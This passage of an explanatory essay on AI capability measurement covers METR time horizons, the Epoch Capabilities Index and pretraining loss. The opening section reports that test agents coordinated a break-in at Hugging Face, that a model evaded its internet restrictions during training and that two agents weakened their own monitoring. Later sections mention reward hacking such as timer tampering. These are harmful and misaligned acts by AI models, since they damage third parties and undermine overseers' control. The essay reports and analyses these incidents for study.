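The participation rate for a single event also depends on which agents are counted. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The first figure shows how common participation was across the whole test, and the second shows how likely an agent was to take part once it was in contact with the others.

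### Early warning or faulty set-up

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and adds that it might be the last one. The argument for calling it a warning is that the agents organised a large attack without human direction, and that the damage was small partly because they were mainly pursuing a test score. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more harm. OpenAI also expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

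The other reading emphasises faults in the set-up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR explains that many of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve as intended, which drives agents to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, it found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is weaker evidence because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the same incident.

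The faults help explain why the agents started looking beyond their tasks and why nobody stopped them. But getting so far into another company's systems also required considerable ability. A much weaker model given the same impossible tasks would probably have failed without anyone outside OpenAI noticing.

Later cases partly test the two readings, because they came after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. On 20 September, an internal model found a gap in its internet restrictions during training. According to Playtech, a monitor flagged the behaviour in about 15 minutes, a researcher began checking three minutes later, and the run stopped after about two and a half hours. This suggests better monitoring can greatly shorten an incident, although the model still tried to get around its limits. The two agents that weakened their monitoring in October were doing ordinary coding work, so an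 impossible test cannot explain their behaviour.

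## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

The agents that broke into Hugging Face clearly had considerable ability, but incidents can't be used to rank models or measure how fast they improve. Researchers mostly use benchmarks for that. Over time, benchmarks become saturated, which means they no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on subjects from history to astronomy. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, with little room to improve because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers can write a harder test, but its scores don't show how much harder it is than the old one.

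METR tries to avoid this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person. A question about programming syntax and a day of debugging can then be measured on the same scale, in familiar units. A model's score is its time horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR calculates it for success rates of both 50% and 80%.

### From tasks to success rates

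METR first chooses tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. For its first study, in March 2025, it combined three collections of tasks to get a wide range of difficulty. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one collection has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress within eight hours. The third, HCAST, supplies many of the tasks in between. Lee describes an eight-hour task, writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests share-trading strategies. One of the longest tasks, at about 30 hours, is to repair the software that steers a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

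Each task must be one coherent piece of work. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to the blog emptysqua.re, these people earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

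The data on how long the tasks take humans are thin. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts per task, and 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

Next, METR's staff use a separate set of practice tasks to choose and adjust the software around each model, so that the model doesn't fail for trivial reasons. They then run the model on the test tasks, normally six times per task. The software can affect the result. When METR moved its tests from its own platform, Vivaria, to a widely used one called Inspect, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower on the same tasks.

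Running a model six times on one task reveals much less about its capability than running it once on each of six tasks, because repeated runs usually have the same outcome. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected under METR's usual statistical assumptions. Models therefore fail mostly because a particular task is beyond them, and less often by chance.

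Automatic scoring also makes reward hacking possible. A model asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer instead. METR searches for such cases with keywords, with other AI models and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. If they miss some cases, the horizon comes out too long. It can also come out too short if they count a run as a failure because the model cheated, since the model might have been able to solve the task properly.

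### The curve and its formula

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time, which METR's approach reduces to two numbers:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is 1/2 whatever b is. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(-1/b).

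Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover b:

- 12 hours is 720 minutes, and 720/70 is about 10.3, so 4^(1/b) = 10.3.
- Taking logarithms, b = ln 4 / ln 10.3, or 1.39/2.33, which is about 0.6.

A value of 0.6 means the odds of success fall by only about a third each time the task doubles in length, so the curve is shallow. Opus 4.6 fails at some tasks that take a person a few minutes and succeeds at some that take days.

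Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler model in 2025. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Success then halves with each additional h of task length, so p(t) = 2^(-t/h). The 80% horizon is always 0.32 h, which for Opus 4.6 would be nearly four hours, more than three times the measured figure. The two curves give these success rates for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

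| Human time for the task | Logistic curve, b = 0.6 | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 6% |

The measured 80% horizon counts against Ord's model for Opus 4.6, at least as a description of the whole set of tasks. The model could still hold within each task. Some 12-hour tasks may suit an agent better than others, and averaging over tasks with different failure rates produces a shallower curve than any single task would. This is plausible because all runs have the same result on a large share of tasks.

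*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares a logistic curve with exponential decay, the shape that Ord's model implies, on mathematical programming puzzles from the Project Euler website. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape, not an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down. The choice of curve therefore matters little for ranking models, but a great deal for predicting success on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon.

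### Why a horizon is not a running time

The 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, like the shorter one of Opus 4.5, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. It does not mean that the agent can run alone for 12 hours.

Agents can also run for much longer than their horizon, as they did in the Fermat project. They had divided the proof into small statements, so much of the project was a collection of shorter tasks in METR's sense, although dividing the proof was itself a hard problem.

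METR has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another occupation.

### Three versions of the task suite

METR has changed its tasks twice since the first study, releasing version 1.1 in January 2026 and version 2 in November. Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

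| Suite | Tasks | Tasks of 8 hours or more | How METR timed the long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 14 | Measured 6; estimated the rest |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 31 | Measured 5; estimated the rest |
| Version 2, November 2026 | Adds much longer tasks and some that need judgement | More than before | Mostly estimated |

The change to version 1.1 moved many time horizons even though the models were the same. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A time horizon therefore depends on the task suite as well as the model, and figures from different versions are comparable only after a correction.

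| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | 95% confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
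| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap heavily, but the order of the two models is more certain than the overlap suggests. Both attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have lengthened both horizons.

All the version 1.1 figures except the one for Opus 4.6 date from January, before METR corrected a mistake involving regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR (2026) reports that the correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. This probably explains why sources give different horizons for Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee it was about 14.5 hours, and a 20% reduction would make that 11.6 hours, close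 to the later figure of 12.

### Readings above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current task suite. To measure a horizon accurately, METR needs many tasks that the model can do and many that it can't. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and almost none longer than 30 hours. Once a model could solve many of the longest tasks, the results showed that its horizon was long but gave little evidence of how long.

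The shallow curve makes this worse. With b at 0.6, a model that succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks has a horizon of 12 hours, but one that succeeds at 60% of them has a horizon of nearly 24. Ten percentage points is about three of the 31 long tasks, so three lucky successes or three undetected cheats could roughly double the result. Becker's account suggests that the real calculation is even more sensitive. He told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

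The 80% horizon of a strong model is easier to estimate, because there are more tasks of about that length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview. If the model's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, four times as long, b would be 1, and the curve would be steeper than that of Opus 4.6. If the 50% horizon were longer, b would be lower. Because the 50% horizon is so uncertain, these numbers don't show whether Mythos Preview was also more consistent.

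METR's chart also omits some of the strongest models. In May, it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR can test only some releases, and it prioritizes those whose horizons would help in judging the risks of autonomous AI.

Longer tasks were the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts, the average for the existing tasks, at least $32,000. Many programmers would also have to take several weeks off from their jobs to take part.

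Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced version 2 on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A result of around 40 hours on version 1.1 would have been mostly extrapolation, because the suite had no tasks that long. The new suite does, so METR can observe where models begin to fail.

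However, most of its human times are estimates. METR is therefore somewhat less uncertain about whether models can do long tasks, but more uncertain about how long those tasks take people. The working-week figure is also rounded, and it cannot be compared directly with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 because the task suite changed.

Naam also cites Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimates that the most powerful available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal capability index instead of testing models on long tasks. The agreement between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but they are probably not independent, because such scores are usually converted into hours using METR's earlier horizons.

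### Artificial tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One of his reasons is that the tasks are contrived, and he draws on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program has to be able to score the result, which leaves less room for open-ended tasks and judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, few tasks require it to use a scarce resource well, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

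METR accepts most of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real economically valuable work, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It rejects the conclusion that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate every job, since most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Version 2 includes some tasks that test judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's own research, far fewer than their horizons would suggest.

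Witkin's objection is a strong reason not to read a horizon as a forecast for office work, but a weaker reason to ignore the measurements. Models with longer horizons do solve harder problems that a computer can check, and such work is valuable in its own right.

### The people behind the times

Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR presents this as evidence of their skill, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare AI with skilled professionals. But these people may work faster than typical programmers. And because each task gets only about four attempts, one or two unusual people can change its official length.

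ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to see how much such problems matter. METR treats each human time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and Opus 4.6's could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

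Ignoring people's failed attempts makes the horizons too short. If someone would have needed 12 hours for a task but runs out of time after eight, their attempt is left out of the average, so the task looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%.

People's lack of familiarity with the tasks has the opposite effect. They lack the background an employee would have, such as past conversations and knowledge of the company's code, so they take longer than someone who does the same work every day. METR agrees that its times probably overstate what an expert would need, and compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor. According to Naam, a specialist in the field could be as much as ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. At that extreme, a 12-hour task on METR's scale would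 take the specialist little more than an hour.

These errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. They matter less for comparisons between models, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon. For the same reason, ErnestScribbler's variations hardly affected the doubling time. Comparisons would be distorted, however, if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. Long tasks would then look too short relative to short ones, and the horizons of the most capable models would be underestimated the most.

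### Half marks

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI progress, has complained that people cite METR's results without mentioning that the standard is 50% success, or that the tasks mostly involve coding. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 70 minutes.

METR publishes both figures and replies that the two have grown at very similar rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. A few broken tasks could then ruin the result, since a model can't score 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

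A 99% horizon would be uncertain because the two formulas give very different values for it. For a model with the horizons of Opus 4.6, the logistic curve gives about 20 seconds, while Ord's model, starting from the same 50% horizon, gives about ten minutes, 30 times as long. The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate, which is a good reason to use it to compare models, but it is a poor guide to which tasks someone can hand over without checking the result. When the result is easy to check, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, a 50% success rate can still be useful because the agent can try again.

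### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve is also based on the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from three minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. They then plotted each task's difficulty for AI against its human time and fitted a line that could bend to follow the data.

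The line was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In that flat range, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes, so a small improvement in capability can increase a model's time horizon tenfold. Going from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger improvement.

To check whether the bend was a quirk of the data, Nguyen and Fithian grouped related tasks into 79 families, fitted their curves to some of the families and predicted the results on the others. Their curves were more accurate than a version of METR's straight-line method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same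 curve.

The finding therefore affects estimates for earlier models more than for current ones. Lee gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, from December 2024. Most of that tenfold increase lies in the flat stretch, so it probably exaggerates how much models improved in those 21 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend. When they plotted their own estimates of each model's ability instead of its horizon, and adjusted the scale, the result almost matched METR's chart. So METR's method may track general ability on these tasks quite well, even where its conversion into human minutes is wrong.

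That conversion depends on how well the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI. It is a good predictor for METR's software tasks as a whole, but not in every field. For tasks that involve understanding video, METR found only a weak connection between human time and difficulty for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the line may bend again among tasks longer than those in version 1.1. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, a small improvement in models will greatly lengthen their horizons. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons could stall while models continue to improve.

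## Measuring general capability with a combined index and with prediction error

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, but two other measures are meant to measure general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it for any particular job.

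### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can become saturated, as MMLU did, but it can also be too hard at first, so that early models all score near zero even if some are much better than others. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki points out in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it would make little sense to test GPT-2 and GPT-3 on most modern benchmarks. The benchmarks of their day were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, only four years after GPT-2.

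Putting several benchmarks on one chart doesn't solve the problem, because each line measures something different. Second Thoughts gives the example of speech recognition, where someone in 2013 could have extended the line to guess the scores for 2015, but couldn't have used it to predict that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016. By 2018, language models beat people on one reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

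### How the index joins benchmarks

The ECI relies on overlap. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. A model that took only the new benchmark can then go on the same scale as a model that took only the old one. The method is a form of item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also used to check METR's tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives Epoch's equation:

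score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the models' actual scores.

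An invented example with two benchmarks and three models shows how this works:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Fitted capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 0.2% | −1 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 95% | 88% | 3 |

1. Give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Some choice of this kind is necessary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave all the scores unchanged.
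2. A model's capability is then the logarithm of its odds of success on the easy benchmark. For B, that is ln(0.73/0.27), or 1. For A it is −1, and for C about 3.
3. On the hard benchmark, the same logarithm is −2 for B and 2 for C. A rise of 2 in capability therefore produces a rise of 4, so the slope is 2. The 50% point lies midway between B and C, so the difficulty is 2.
4. Model A provides a check. The equation gives 2 × (−1 − 2) = −6, and σ(−6) is 0.2%, which matches A's score.

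The fitted capabilities rise by 2 from each model to the next. Progress seems to slow on the easy benchmark, where scores rise by 46 and then 22 percentage points, and to accelerate sharply on the hard one, where they rise by 12 and then 76 points. A fourth model that scored 98% on the hard benchmark would get a capability of 4, even if nobody had run it on the easy one.

Real scores never fit this neatly, and the data are sparse. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has scores on only a minority of them. The ECI also treats each benchmark as a single question, whereas a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

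The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, so fixing the scores of two models is enough to set the scale. In the example, putting B at 130 and C at 150 would make each unit worth ten points and put A at 110. Epoch sets its scale in much the same way, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Lewis, GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version of Epoch's scale.

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point rise is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On 17 November, Epoch put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

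A high ECI means that a model tends to score well on the benchmarks in the index, and the mix of benchmarks affects which model ranks highest. Lewis notes that if Epoch added several hard coding tests, a model that was especially good at coding would move up. Two models with the same score can therefore differ a good deal in how well they do a particular job.

### Loss and perplexity

Developers build a modern language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers then use other methods, mainly reinforcement learning, to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool,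 partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

To calculate the loss, researchers show the model text that they kept out of its training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is that probability. Suppose a model gave the right token probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% at three points in a program:

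- The three values of −ln(p) are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30.
- Their average, the loss, is 1.03.
- Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

The badly predicted token accounts for about three-quarters of the total, so a model with a low loss must seldom be very surprised.

### OpenAI's published record

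Companies rarely publish these numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI released the figures for its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a held-out part of its own code. It reported log-perplexity, which is the same as loss.

GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. This looks like a small change given how much more the later model can do.

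Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, which limits the measure's value for forecasting. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, adds that a link between loss and mathematical ability doesn't prove that one caused the other, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

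Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR notes that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, would suggest a slowdown.

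The factor of seven depends heavily on the slow period, which included some fast progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That took at most 15 months, so the rate was at least 0.06 a year, about three times the average for the whole period. Progress then nearly stopped, and thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, has a similar loss. METR's comparison is therefore between a burst of progress and an average that includes a long stall.

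A forum comment, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up: it had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If catching up is the main cause, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research. A fall at the same rate through 2027 would be hard to explain that way.

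Part of the pattern could also be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by about 11% even though the model predicts the text equally well. The change could have hidden real progress in 2024. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it would not produce the recent fall unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Toby Ord, who proposed the constant-failure-rate model of time horizons, also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

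The choice of text also matters. Pachocki acknowledges that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general ability, because of what OpenAI trained them on. Similarly, a company that puts more code into its training data could lower its model's loss on code without improving as much on other text.

For these reasons, one company's loss usually can't be compared with another's. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base is an exception, because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and got permission to use the same test set. MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on that set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies with different tokenizers could report bits per byte, which measures loss relative to the length of the original text, but they would still need to test on the same text.

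### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss in this way. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

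The first objection is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own figures, which he set beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
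| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

OpenAI did not train GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 to reason at length, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher in the table. Loss therefore still seems a reasonable guide among models with similar later training, but a poor one otherwise. Pachocki accepts this limit, writing that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

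Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the measured loss, which can change with the training set-up and even the format of the test. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Researchers have so far tried to make loss as low as possible, but under a limit, a company might prefer a measurement method that made its loss look higher.

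The third objection concerns a limit's effect on research. A company at the limit could still improve its models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this potentially more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goal. Lorica (2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

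These last two objections count against loss as a legal or voluntary limit, but they matter much less for someone who only wants to know how fast models are improving. For that purpose, loss has an advantage over the amount of computing used in training, the measure that outsiders most often estimate, because loss also reflects better pretraining methods. IT之家 reports Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Faisal says this is far less than outsiders had assumed, because better methods had replaced raw computing power.

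### What "twice as capable" could mean

Lewis raises a more basic objection, which applies to every measure of AI capability. To tell whether progress is speeding up, or how much better one model is than another, people need a scale on which each unit is the same size. To say "twice as capable", they also need a true zero. Celsius has equal units, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful.

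The ECI has no true zero, so ratios between its scores are meaningless. In the example above, model C's score was three times model B's when they were 3 and 1, but only 15% higher after rescaling to 150 and 130, though neither model had changed. Similarly, Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 3% higher than GPT-6 Astra's 169, but this doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is 3% more capable.

Differences in ECI are more meaningful than ratios, but they depend on the choice of curve. The steps from A to B and from B to C came out equal because the equation uses the logistic curve. A curve based on the normal distribution, applied to the easy benchmark alone, would make the second step about 15% smaller than the first. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because a different curve would alter small gaps without changing the broad picture.

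Lewis worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers design new tests to separate the models available at the time, and tests released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. The equation can distinguish a steeper test from a stronger model only if scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape, which he doubts. The change in benchmarks could help explain why the ECI began to rise faster in 2024. Models trained to reason appeared at about that time, but so did many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which suited those models.

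Epoch AI found the same acceleration in time horizons and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch suggests that the acceleration may be missing there because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Lewis instead sees the result as a hint that the acceleration came from the newer, steeper tests, since WeirdML has a relatively shallow slope. Both explanations fit, and one benchmark isn't enough to choose between them.

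Pretraining loss has units of a fixed size, but they measure prediction rather than intelligence. Lewis compares them to reaction times, since a person who responds in half the time is twice as fast but not twice as intelligent. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if that minimum were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.30.

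### Does the objection apply to hours and rankings?

Human hours have a true zero and equal units, so it is meaningful to say that one model's time horizon is twice another's. Lewis argues that having twice the time horizon is still not the same as being twice as capable. He gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd.

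The ratio also depends on the success rate. The horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate, but only 1.4 times at 80%. Neither figure is wrong, so "twice as capable" is ambiguous unless the success rate is specified.

Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty for them. He could recall an answer from the multiplication table much faster than a child could work it out, and he might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student could solve quickly. Few people would conclude that mathematical ability differs by the same enormous ratios. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of capability than the horizon itself, and each doubling of the horizon is a step of about the same size. We could then compare steps, but "twice as capable" would again have no meaning.

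The argument is weaker if capability means usefulness. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and for someone with a backlog of 12-hour programming jobs, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may have been worth more than all the earlier steps. Lewis grants that this reading is not crazy, though it holds only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the jobs.

Ratios of hours are also unaffected by any error that multiplies every human time by the same factor, but they can be very uncertain. By Lee's figures, GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, so the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 is 1,440 times as long. METR's confidence interval for that horizon is 5 to 66 hours, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 600 to about 7,900.

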